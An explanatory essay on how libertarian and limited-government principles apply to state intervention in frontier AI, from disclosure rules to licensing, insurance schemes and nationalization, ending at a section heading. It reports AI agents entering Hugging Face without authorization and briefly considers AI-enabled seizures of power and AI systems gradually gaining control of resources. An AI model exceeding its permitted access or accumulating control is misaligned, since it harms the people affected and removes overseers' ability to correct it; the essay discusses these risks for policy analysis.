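# Limited-government commitments and state intervention in frontier AI

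## What limited government means, and what states are asked to do about frontier AI

Limited government is the view that the state should keep to a few functions and act under rules that officials cannot change at will. Libertarians, classical liberals and many conservatives hold it. Libertarians usually start from individual rights and think the state should do little more than protect them. Classical liberals also favour markets and personal liberty, but they accept a state that provides defence, courts and some public goods. Conservatives who want less government tend to worry about the effects of a large state on families, local communities and inherited institutions.

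Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. A small number of companies, most of them American, do that work. The case for state control over these companies used to rest largely on forecasts. In July 2026, however, many AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) entered the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorization. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, by the law firm Baker Botts (2026), places the incident within a wave of autonomous security breaches. By November, AI was also an electoral issue. In one exit poll at the US midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).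 Democrats won both houses, and the bills now in circulation would create powers that supporters of a small state would normally oppose.

### Four grounds for limiting the state

Some people want to limit the state because they believe individuals have rights that it may not override. The best-known modern version of this position is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Someone who holds this view can accept courts that make an AI developer pay for damage, and perhaps a ban on conduct that puts strangers in grave danger, but not the state taking a share of the company merely because the public would profit.

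Others distrust officials' knowledge and motives. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central office can collect it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock added that officials pursue their own interests much as everyone else does. Both points count most against rules that require an agency to predict a technology's course. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of the 1992 American statute on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A sceptic of this kind can accept liability after the fact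 and light duties to provide information much more easily than licensing.

A constitutional objection concerns who decides, and by what procedure. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report safety test results to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would take about one email every few months from each of roughly five companies. Some conservatives still objected, because the administration had based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial mobilization. They could in principle accept a much heavier duty if Congress enacted it. Of the four grounds for objection, this is the most specific to the United States. A complaint about executive orders has less force in a parliamentary system, where the government normally has a majority in the legislature.

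Another reason to limit government is fear of tyranny. People with this fear judge a power by the worst person who might hold it, not the average one. In June 2026 the Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño warned that a new federal role in the release of AI models could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* set his warning beside the case of Anthropic, an AI developer that had sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology. People who fear tyranny can accept strict rules if several independent bodies share the power to enforce them. They object most to giving one executive control of the models themselves. Some also worry about a private company having that control, so the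 fear alone does not determine whether they support state intervention.

### Scope and capacity

In *State-Building* (2004), Francis Fukuyama distinguished a state's scope, or how many things it tries to do, from its strength, or how well it does them. Strength in this sense is usually called state capacity. Late Victorian Britain is a fair example of small scope with high capacity. Around 1890 its central and local government spent roughly a tenth of national income, yet it recruited civil servants by competitive examination, collected its taxes and kept a navy meant to match the next two largest fleets combined.

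On frontier AI the United States has been closer to the reverse, with large ambitions and a very small office to carry them out. The federal body that tests AI models, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the office hired and dismissed a director within days in April 2026, lost his replacement a few months later, and has stopped publishing its research.

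A government can add capacity while adding very little scope, and this is roughly what Winter and Bullock recommend. They want governments to avoid overregulating now and to spend heavily on expertise, information and flexible legal authority, so that officials can act competently if a serious danger appears. Their proposal widens the state's scope somewhat, because it includes a new duty to report, but it mostly adds capacity, so "more government" is too coarse a description of what people are arguing about. Weak capacity can even push a state towards harsher measures. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that argues for making society more resilient to AI misuse, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that when ordinary policymaking is slow and blocked, unilateral executive action starts to look like the only way to get anything done.

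### From disclosure to ownership

The interventions available to states range from disclosure duties, the lightest, through state testing bodies, pre-release review, audits, export controls, licensing, moratoria and equity stakes to full state ownership, the heaviest. Heavier interventions give the state more say over who may build or release a model. The order is rough, because a voluntary review can constrain companies more than a compulsory audit if they fear the consequences of refusing.

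Disclosure rules require companies either to publish information (transparency) or to send it to an agency (reporting). Agencies can ask for more sensitive material because it isn't published. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require frontier developers to publish the kind of safety policies they were already writing voluntarily. The European Union's Code of Practice requires more, including a report on how each model complies with the company's safety framework.

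A state testing body examines models but cannot block their release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American body test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* in The Decoder. Pre-release review makes such testing a step before launch. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. According to *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* on Mondaq, the order also gives officials a part in choosing the trusted partners but sets no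 criteria for the choice.

Auditors check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. Six companies accepted outside auditors in a voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

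Export controls restrict who abroad may buy chips but leave developers free to build what they like at home. They also give officials wide discretion. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

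Licensing gives the state a veto. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act comes closest to a true licence, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

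A moratorium bans AI development itself, temporarily or permanently. The Ban Superintelligence Act, whose sponsors include Senator Bernie Sanders, combines a ban with a permit system. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license work on "advanced" AI, decide what counts as advanced, and have complete access to the laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

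In the strongest interventions, the state becomes an owner. It can take an equity stake, as the US government did in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, or take over frontier AI development entirely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that the US government will bar private companies from building the most powerful systems and run a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. People call equity stakes, profit shares and directed partnerships "soft" nationalization, and outright ownership "hard" nationalization.

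These measures also differ in timing. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) separates preventive interventions, such as licensing and pre-deployment testing, from responsive ones, such as incident reporting. Prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible, but it requires officials to foresee the harm, which Hayek's followers doubt they can do. Curl and Rozenshtein add that enforcing restrictions on dangerous capabilities often requires centralized power. A single instrument therefore cannot fully satisfy someone who fears both catastrophe and concentrated power.

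### When an intervention is extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to judge how far an intervention departs from ordinary government. They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it has three marks: it is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials anticipate; it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm; and it bypasses normal lawmaking. It need not have all three, but the more marks it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Applied to three items from the list, the marks give this result:

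| Intervention | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release review (June 2026 order) | Yes, though a model had already found thousands of unknown software flaws | Slightly: a delay of up to 30 days for developers who take part | Yes: it rests on an executive order |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes: chipmakers and foreign buyers, most of whom plan no harm | Partly: Congress passed the underlying law, but officials decide what to allow |
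| Licensing under the MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes: every developer of an advanced model | No, if Congress passes it |

Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary evaluation low on their scale and call export controls modest, since countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. They consider licensing far more demanding. But they were writing when the June order was still a rumour, and later events make their rating of voluntary evaluation look too low. The administration finalized its review framework in August but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If so, the burden on developers is heavier than the word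 "voluntary" suggests, though outsiders cannot easily check this without access to the framework.

The table also shows that a heavier intervention is not necessarily more extraordinary. A licence enacted by Congress is heavier than the June review but does better on lawmaking. Whether a believer in limited government should object more to the licence or the review depends on her reasons for that belief. Those who doubt what officials can know will care most about the precautionary mark, those who start from rights about the burden on people who have done no harm, and constitutionalists about the bypassing of lawmaking. None of these marks captures the fear of tyranny, because someone with that fear would object even if a legislature nationalized every laboratory by proper procedure after a proven disaster.

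### Application, exception and revision

A classical liberal might support licensing frontier models for different reasons. It is an application of her principle if she holds that nobody ever had a right to endanger thousands of strangers, so the principle already allowed licensing. It is an exception if she thinks licensing is wrong as a rule but sets the rule aside for this one danger. It is a revision if she has concluded that she was mistaken about the state in general and has given the principle up. She votes for licensing in all three cases, but her reason is likely to affect what she supports next.

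One piece of evidence is how she treats other technologies that she believes are equally dangerous. Winter and Bullock remark that almost nobody can seriously defend a private right to buy unlimited nuclear weapons. Someone who accepts state control of those weapons, and thinks frontier AI is comparably dangerous, is applying a principle when she extends the control to AI. If she would leave an equally dangerous biological technique uncontrolled, she is making an exception for AI. If she starts to favour licences for much milder products, she has probably revised her commitment to limited government. Whether the dangers are comparable is open to dispute because, as Winter and Bullock concede, nuclear weapons exist while AI on the scale of the industrial revolution is still only a possibility. In their view, opposition to all regulation typically depends on doubt about how capable the systems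 will become. Two people who fully share a principle can therefore still disagree about regulating AI because they forecast its capabilities differently.

Stated limits also help distinguish an exception to limited government from a change of mind. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of strong measures whether they would also restrict open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), require approval for every new release, or control the movement of researchers between countries. Someone who is making an exception should have answers to these questions.

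The same goes for an end point. Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. A campaign group called Irreplaceable wants a halt to all frontier development, which its director defends as a pause that would give Congress time to write good legislation, according to the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Neither is making a limited-government argument, but their proposals differ in whether they could end. The campaign's halt could end once Congress had legislated, though a fixed expiry date would be firmer evidence that it will. The lack of an end point does not prove that someone has revised her principle, however. Nobody expects the prohibition on private nuclear weapons to lapse, and a person who is applying her principle to AI has no more reason to name a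 date. The end point should be considered alongside how she treats comparable dangers. What she said about those dangers before AI became an issue is better evidence than what she says now, because it is easy to reinterpret one's principles afterwards to fit a new position.

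## How libertarian principles about harm can justify restricting AI developers

Almost every supporter of limited government accepts that the state may stop one person from injuring another. If frontier AI development injures people, or puts them in enough danger, the same principle allows the state to restrict it. But a developer that trains a model has usually not hurt anyone yet and may never do so, so whether the principle applies depends on how a theory of liberty treats risk.

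### Mill's rules for selling poison

The usual starting point is the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which allows society to compel a person only to prevent harm to others. Mill applied it to risk as well as actual harm, writing that conduct leaves the province of liberty when it carries "a definite risk of damage, either to an individual or to the public". He thought society should tolerate "merely contingent" injury, such as the loss to society when a drinker makes himself less useful, for the sake of freedom. He did not say how probable a definite risk has to be.

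Harm to others also does not always justify interference. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession hurts the people he beats, but Mill thought society should interfere only if the winner had used force, fraud or treachery. An illustrator who loses her clients to an image generator is in much the same position, so her loss alone gives the state no reason to restrict AI under Mill's principle.

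Mill protected sellers less than people often suppose. He regarded trade as a social act, and he supported free trade because it produces cheap and good products, not on grounds of individual liberty. He thought the state could in principle regulate trade to prevent adulteration or protect workers in dangerous jobs. He held that when the state makes a product hard to obtain, the liberty at stake is the buyer's. So in a dispute over a dangerous AI model, the public's interest in using it should count for more than the company's interest in selling it.

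Mill's discussion of poisons comes closest to the AI case. He argued that the state would be right to ban poisons if people used them only for murder, but that they also have innocent uses, which a ban would prevent. He therefore proposed warning labels and a register in which the shopkeeper records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would make poison expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible to get. The equivalents for AI would be disclosure rules, identity checks on customers who want dangerous capabilities, and logs that investigators can consult after a crime.

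Mill even accepted licences in one trade, the sale of alcohol for drinking on the premises. He wanted only people of known good conduct to hold them, and to lose them if they repeatedly allowed breaches of the peace there. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs to make drink harder to get. By analogy, he might accept a licence that a frontier developer could lose through misconduct, but probably not one designed to keep the number of developers small.

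Mill's register of poison sales works because a poisoner usually kills only a few people and the police can trace him afterwards. After an attack with a pathogen, the police would be using such records too late to save most of the victims, and an open-weight model has no seller to keep them. A follower of Mill therefore has reason to support earlier and stricter controls, even though Mill distrusted them. He warned that governments abuse prevention more easily than punishment, because they can fairly describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier. That reasoning applies to a general-purpose AI model as strongly as to almost any product.

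### Nozick on risk

Mill was a utilitarian, and many libertarians would rather start from rights. Their main text is chapter 4 of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick pictures a boundary around each person that others may not cross without consent. He then asks why a society should forbid any crossing, as long as the person who crosses pays the victim enough to leave him no worse off.

Nozick would prohibit some harmful acts even if the victims were compensated, partly because of the fear that allowing them would cause. A man who breaks his arm in a fall and collects $2,000 may feel that he did well out of it. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. If this were allowed, everybody else would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate the people who were frightened but never attacked. Nozick adds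 that some injuries may be beyond compensation, and that the person who causes an injury may not have the money. Even if he pays, he gets the whole benefit of the deal, since the victim only gets back to where he started and might have bargained for more.

Nozick also argues against forbidding every boundary crossing that lacks prior consent. Such a ban would punish people for accidents and rule out useful activities whose victims nobody can identify in advance. He would therefore allow some crossings with compensation afterwards, provided they do not cause general fear. He admits that he has no precise principle for deciding which ones to allow.

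Risk makes the problem worse, because it is hard to say how much of it a person may impose on others. Natural-rights theorists believe that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. But a one-in-100-million chance of destroying a $1 million house also has an expected cost (probability multiplied by size) of a penny, and forbidding every act that risky would rule out much of ordinary life. Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled place to set the threshold. Trains may endanger a passer-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette with enough empty chambers would. Societies still let them run because they are worth having, and somebody has to make that judgment.

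He describes three possible rules for a risky act, and each has a counterpart in AI policy:

| Nozick's rule | Counterpart for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Forbid the act and punish it, even if it hurts nobody | A moratorium, or a licence that the state can refuse |
| Allow it if the actor compensates the people it actually harms | Liability after the fact |
| Allow it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk | Payment in advance |

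Nozick thought that the third rule might be the next best option where the harm is death, because nobody can compensate the dead. But calculating and making all the payments would be enormously expensive. He considered a cheaper alternative from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since each gains the same freedom in return. That is plausible for driving but much less so for frontier AI, where a handful of companies create the risk and almost nobody can impose a similar one on them.

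The chapter's best-known claim is that people who forbid a risky act for their own safety may owe compensation to the person they restrict. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban forces him to pay for taxis, so those who gain safety from the ban should compensate him for this disadvantage. But Nozick denied that people owe compensation to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or that neighbours owe it to a manufacturer they prevent from using an efficient but dangerous process. He defined disadvantage as being worse off than people normally are, which doesn't include merely losing one's most profitable option.

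Under this test, an AI company that has to cancel a training run but can still sell its existing models would have no claim to compensation. A start-up with nothing else to sell is a harder case, because Nozick thought compensation might be due if the dangerous process were someone's only way to earn a living. But its engineers and investors could normally use their skills and money elsewhere. A libertarian who accepts this chapter's argument can therefore support a ban on a sufficiently dangerous training run without compensating the developer.

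The next chapter gives less support to licensing. Suppose that several developers each pose a tolerable risk but together pose an intolerable one. Nozick thought other people could jointly prohibit the combined risk. But he also held that a group has only the rights its members had as individuals, and no individual has the right to choose which risk-takers may continue. A licensing agency makes that choice whenever it grants or refuses a licence. Nozick also considered it needlessly strict to ban every act in such a set. His principles therefore give a licensing agency no clear authority, and they don't provide a good justification for a total ban either.

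Other libertarians think Nozick conceded far too much. The philosopher Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, calls Nozick's principles of risk and compensation highly dubious. He cites the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, who replied to Nozick in 1977 that once people may use force against someone because his activities are "risky", "the sky is the limit". Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, described Nozick's solution for risky acts that are not aggressive as "radically mistaken". AI development is such an act when the developer means no harm. Nozick conceded that he had not worked out the details of his principle of compensation.

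In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard allowed force only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". His follower Walter Block accepts the risks of nuclear power and of aircraft flying over houses on similar grounds. On this view, the state could not act until somebody began an attack with an AI model, and it could do nothing to prevent an accident. The rule seems too strict. If a man stacked dynamite against his neighbour's wall as decoration, few people would make the neighbour wait until he lit the fuse. But Rothbard's objection to letting officials act on risk without a stated limit is still serious, and Nozick did not supply that limit.

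### The part of the loss that a company cannot pay

A second version of the argument rests on economics and does not depend on deciding when a risk violates someone's rights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes it in his May 2026 essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*. Ball describes himself as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses, and is sceptical of existential risk. But he supports a state role in managing catastrophic risk, and one of his four reasons is that companies have too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

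Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and does damage *H*, and the company responsible is worth *W*. If the courts hold the company liable for all the damage, it loses *H* if it can afford to pay and *W* if it can't. Its expected loss is therefore *p* · min(*H*, *W*), while society's is *p* · *H*. The two are equal as long as *H* is no greater than *W*.

In Ball's example, a criminal uses a model from Anthropic in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, and Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company can lose at most its own value, or 16% of the damage. Ball gives no probability, but if the chance of such an attack were 1%, the company's expected loss would be $8 billion and society's would be $50 billion. The company would therefore gain from spending up to $8 billion to remove the danger completely, while society would gain from spending up to $50 billion.

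Most precautions reduce a danger without eliminating it. For example, a round of safety testing might cost $1 billion and lower the probability of the attack from 1% to 0.95%. That would save society $2.5 billion in expected damage but the company only $0.4 billion, so a company that considers just its own losses would not pay for it.

Liability after the fact, the remedy libertarians usually prefer, can work well for a $50 million accident or even a $50 billion one. It fails only where the damage exceeds the company's worth, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The argument therefore supports intervention only against very large disasters, and doesn't justify rules about, for example, algorithmic pricing. For such disasters, the measure closest to libertarian principles is to require developers to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. But no insurer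 could pay a $5 trillion claim, so for risks of that size the state would have to require particular precautions, limit the activity, or accept that part of the loss will go uncovered.

The 16% figure could be too high or too low. A court might hold the criminal responsible rather than Anthropic, in which case the company would face less of the loss or none. But executives care about their reputations and their own safety as well as the share price. If the company were worth $2.5 trillion, it would face half the loss.

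A stronger reply is that the calculation leaves out the benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If AI is similar, its developers also ignore most of the good they do and may be building too little AI. This counts heavily against a moratorium, which would give up the benefits along with the risk, but it doesn't excuse developers from the $1 billion round of testing, which would leave the benefits almost untouched.

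### Paying before the disaster

Liability doesn't work when the disaster is human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Ordinary insurance doesn't help either, because an insurer would sell a cheap policy against extinction, knowing that it would never have to pay a claim. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with extinction risk from AI, has proposed what he calls "apocalypse insurance". The developer would have to pay everyone it endangers in advance before being allowed to proceed. This is essentially Nozick's third rule. Soares thinks that someone who gambles with other people's lives and keeps the winnings is in effect stealing from them, so a libertarian can demand the payment without giving up any principle.

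The developer's bill is the number of people multiplied by the value of each life and the probability of extinction. If there are 8 billion people and each life is valued, for illustration, at $1 million, a probability of one in a thousand means the developer owes $8 trillion, or $1,000 a person. That is ten times what the company in Ball's example is worth, so the charge amounts to a ban. At one in a million, the developer owes $8 billion, or $1 a person, which such a company could pay. The bill equals the company's whole value at a probability of one in 10,000, or one in 100,000 if each life is valued at $10 million, which is closer to the figures American agencies use.

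Soares doubts that the world has the institutions to run such a scheme, and he was not proposing it as a finished policy. He asks instead for states to enforce an international shutdown, which he regards as a last resort.

The most obvious difficulty is who sets *p*, since it cannot be calculated from past cases. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with strong records and 3% among AI specialists. With lives valued at $1 million, the industry would owe about $30 trillion on the first estimate and $240 trillion on the second. But in the online debate that followed Soares's proposal, one participant used the same 0.38%, valued the world at 20 years of economic output and spread the payments over 77 years. That came to about $100 billion a year, which the largest technology companies together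 might just be able to pay. The same forecast can therefore lead to either a ban or a heavy tax, depending on seemingly minor accounting choices about how to value the loss and schedule the payments.

A prediction market cannot easily estimate the risk of extinction, since nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Courts or private assessors could make the estimate instead of an agency, but they would have no better data. Whoever makes it could close a company by raising the figure tenfold, and the company would have no good way to show that the figure was wrong. Libertarians who distrust officials' knowledge, or who fear tyranny, have reason to dislike this power even if they accept that endangering people wrongs them.

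Some critics also complain that people can invent a harm to justify almost any restriction. For example, a believer might want to ban gay sex on the grounds that God will punish the whole city with a hurricane. Soares's defenders answer that courts can reject claims with no basis in fact. That answer works where people broadly agree about causes, as they do about lead dust from a factory. People agree to some extent about AI-assisted cyberattacks, especially since the Hugging Face breach, but they do not agree about extinction, which is the risk the insurance is meant to cover.

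If the charge for imposing a risk depends on its size, the same reasoning would not ban aviation, even though aircraft fly over people who never agreed to the risk. Suppose a person on the ground has a one-in-100-million chance each year of dying in a plane crash. At $1 million a life, the airlines owe that person one cent a year. Collecting and paying out that money would cost more than the amount owed, which is a good reason not to require it, and most people also benefit from air travel. However, the theory still has a gap. Anyone who permits a one-cent risk but forbids a $1,000 risk has drawn a line between them, and neither Nozick nor Soares derives that line from anyone's rights.

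Payment is also a doubtful substitute for consent. In ordinary trade the seller may refuse. One participant in the debate said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million in his current circumstances, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. If everyone must agree, one refusal stops the project, and among 8 billion people some are certain to refuse. If the developer may pay without agreement, it is buying something the owner never offered for sale. Nozick allowed payment without consent where negotiation is too costly, but he excluded acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated. Risking extinction seems to be such an act, at least for people who take the risk seriously. Young children cannot consent, and on most forecasts they have more years to lose.

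Soares would let developers borrow against their future success to pay the charge, which creates a loophole. A company that had planned to keep 10% of the wealth created by a superintelligence could offer to keep 9% instead and call the difference its premium. This might nominally cover the whole charge without reducing the danger to anyone. But without some such arrangement, the charge could block a project that is very unlikely to kill everyone and very likely to make them all rich.

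The scheme works worst for a seizure of power that some people welcome. Suppose a few companies use AI to take control of a country, and a third of the population is pleased. The harm principle easily covers this case, because the supporters cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. But the price no longer makes sense, because some people would pay to bring the takeover about, and the loss to the others depends on how the new rulers behave. Liability would not deter the companies either, because after a successful takeover they would control the courts and own far more than before. A libertarian who fears such a takeover has good grounds to prevent it, but doing so requires limits on who may hold such power, and those limits have to bind governments as well as companies.

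The argument also doesn't cover a gradual loss of control through lawful trade. AI systems could become better than people at every job and slowly buy up the world's land and resources without anyone using force or fraud. Humans would then be in the position of Mill's disappointed competitors. One reply is that people who own enough property beforehand could live off the rents. Sceptics answer that a much cleverer trading partner would soon persuade them to part with that property. A libertarian would need a principle other than the harm principle to object to the loss of control itself.

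### Why libertarians who fear extinction ask for regulation

A simpler argument, based on the usual effects of regulation rather than on compensation or rights, has also persuaded some libertarians online. Many libertarians value technological progress and oppose regulation because it raises costs and slows research. But a libertarian who expects the next stage of AI progress to kill everyone wants it to slow down. She can support regulation without believing that officials are wise or that a government test would catch a dangerous superintelligence. She only needs to believe that regulation will slow AI progress, as she has always said it does, and so give researchers more time to make AI safe.

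A libertarian who judges rules by their results is applying her principle when she supports regulation. A libertarian who opposes regulation because it violates people's rights cannot justify it by the same reasoning. He would have to show, as Soares tries to do, that the developers are violating rights first.

Libertarians who argue for restricting AI developers tend to be very pessimistic about AI, partly because those who are only slightly worried do not overcome their dislike of regulation. The advocates' pessimism is therefore no evidence that libertarians in general expect AI to go badly.

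A person can accept the danger and still oppose the regulation. Participants in the debate illustrated this with invented numbers. Without government action, superintelligence arrives in 10 years, with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a good future. With government action, it arrives in 20 years and the chance of extinction falls to 80%, but in three-quarters of the futures in which people survive, they live under an authoritarian government. The chance of survival doubles to 20%, but the chance of a good future falls from 10% to 5%. Whether to support the regulation then depends on how bad life under that government would be compared with extinction.

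Others doubted that delay is always useful. One argued that halting chip production for a year in 2003 would have postponed AI by a year without improving safety research, because there was hardly anything to study. A ban on starting very large training runs could have a similar weakness. Developers would keep improving their methods and saving up computing power, then advance suddenly when the ban ended, and safety researchers would have no stronger models to examine in the meantime. The same critic thought a delay between training a model and releasing it, for safety evaluations, might be more productive.

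## The argument for conceding the state a narrow role early

People may support a state role in frontier AI, even if they do not believe the state deserves one, because they expect officials to step in anyway and want to set limits on that role first. This reasoning does not depend on whether developers violate anyone's rights, and it appeals most to people who distrust the government. The economist Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball both made this argument in the spring of 2026. Cowen had been telling libertarians since 2020 that they needed a capable state, and several had told him he was wrong.

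### State capacity libertarianism

Cowen wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *What libertarianism has become and will become*, published on New Year's Day 2020, that the libertarian movement had hollowed out. One branch had drifted towards the politician Ron Paul and the alt-right, while the other was still respectable but won few converts. He thought that old-style libertarianism had little to offer on problems such as climate change, and that the "smart" libertarians had already moved to a new position, which he named state capacity libertarianism.

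Cowen defined state capacity libertarianism in eleven propositions. He argued that markets are powerful but need a strong state to maintain them, for example by keeping foreign governments out of elections and writing workable law for intellectual property and the internet. He added that a strong state need not be large or tyrannical. He thought Denmark should have a smaller government, but he counted it among the freer and more secure places in the world. He attributed some American failures to too much regulation, and others to a government that cannot relieve traffic, improve schools or run a working immigration court. He conceded that a rapid increase in state capacity can be very dangerous, as it was in Japan and Germany, and said he was not calling for massive regulation of large technology companies.

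The economist David Henderson replied eight days later in an essay for the Hoover Institution. He worried mainly about what he called latent power. Even if Cowen's followers dislike drug prohibition as much as other libertarians do, they will have helped to build a state that can enforce it more easily, and they may not be the ones who decide how to use that state. Henderson also doubted that American schools lack capacity, since real spending per pupil had risen by about 41% in 29 years and the schools were still mediocre. He blamed incentives, because officials spend other people's money and have little reason to care about the cost, while a shopper who buys steak spends his own money and gets what he pays for.

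The schools example is about how much the state spends, which is not what Cowen meant by capacity. A commenter made this objection when Henderson (2020), in *State Capacity Versus Libertarianism*, drew attention to his essay on Econlib. Henderson answered, "That could well be," and complained that Cowen had not made his meaning clear. Henderson's point about latent power still holds, however, because a tax office that collects money efficiently can collect it for any purpose.

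Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, gave a qualified "no" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tyler Cowen on "State Capacity Libertarianism" II*. He complained that Cowen had not said how to measure state capacity, or how to distinguish areas where the state needs more of it from areas it should leave alone. Rich countries may have capable governments because they are rich, rather than the other way round. Somin added that a government that can restrict immigration and wage a war on drugs already has the capacity to do 10 or 20% less of both. He advised libertarians to focus on finding things the state could stop doing, because many others already work on making it better at what it does.

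The Mises Institute's *Thoughts on Tyler Cowen’s “State Capacity Libertarianism”* rejected the whole idea. It argued that no third way exists between state and market, whatever the technology, and that government makes a society less capable "in each and every case". Anyone who believes that will refuse the state even a narrow role in AI. The Daily Economy's *Private Governance, Not State Capacity* was friendlier. Its author accused Cowen of assuming that only the government will deal with problems, and argued that voluntary bodies can also make rules, enforce contracts and build roads. But the author admitted struggling to give examples when friends asked for them.

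Murphy and O’Reilly (2020), in *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism*, tested the idea statistically. If Cowen is right, free markets should do more for growth in countries with competent governments. The two economists therefore estimated an equation of this form across many countries:

growth = *a* + *b* · *F* + *c* · *S* + *d* · (*F* × *S*) + controls

Here *F* is a country's score for economic freedom, from 0 to 10, and *S* is its state capacity. A positive *d* would mean that freedom and capacity strengthen each other, while a negative *d* would mean that each matters less when a country already has plenty of the other. The controls included income at the start of each period. The fullest version also controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as culture, and for shocks that hit every country at once.

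They tried four measures of capacity. The first was a standard international rating of government effectiveness, and the second averaged that rating with a score for control of corruption. The third used experts' judgments about taxation, public goods, control of territory and schooling. The fourth measured roughly how far a country has the institutions of a social democracy, including a large state.

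For the first measure and growth between 1995 and 2015, *d* was −0.454. One more point of economic freedom was associated with about 1.5 percentage points more annual growth where government effectiveness was two standard deviations below average, about 0.6 points more where it was average, and only 0.1 more where it was one standard deviation above. The first three measures showed this pattern, though it was weaker for the third. The fourth showed no reliable pattern.

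Murphy and O'Reilly concluded that economic freedom and state capacity are, roughly, substitutes. They found no sign that more capacity brings faster growth to a country that already has free markets, which counts against Cowen. But capacity did seem to help where economic freedom was very low, even after they controlled for income and culture, so critics cannot dismiss it as a mere by-product of wealth. The freedom score also includes the quality of the courts, which is partly a measure of state capacity. The test covers only growth in ordinary times, so it could miss other benefits of capacity. Officials who can tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one might make a country much safer without raising its annual growth.

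### What Cowen wants from the state on AI

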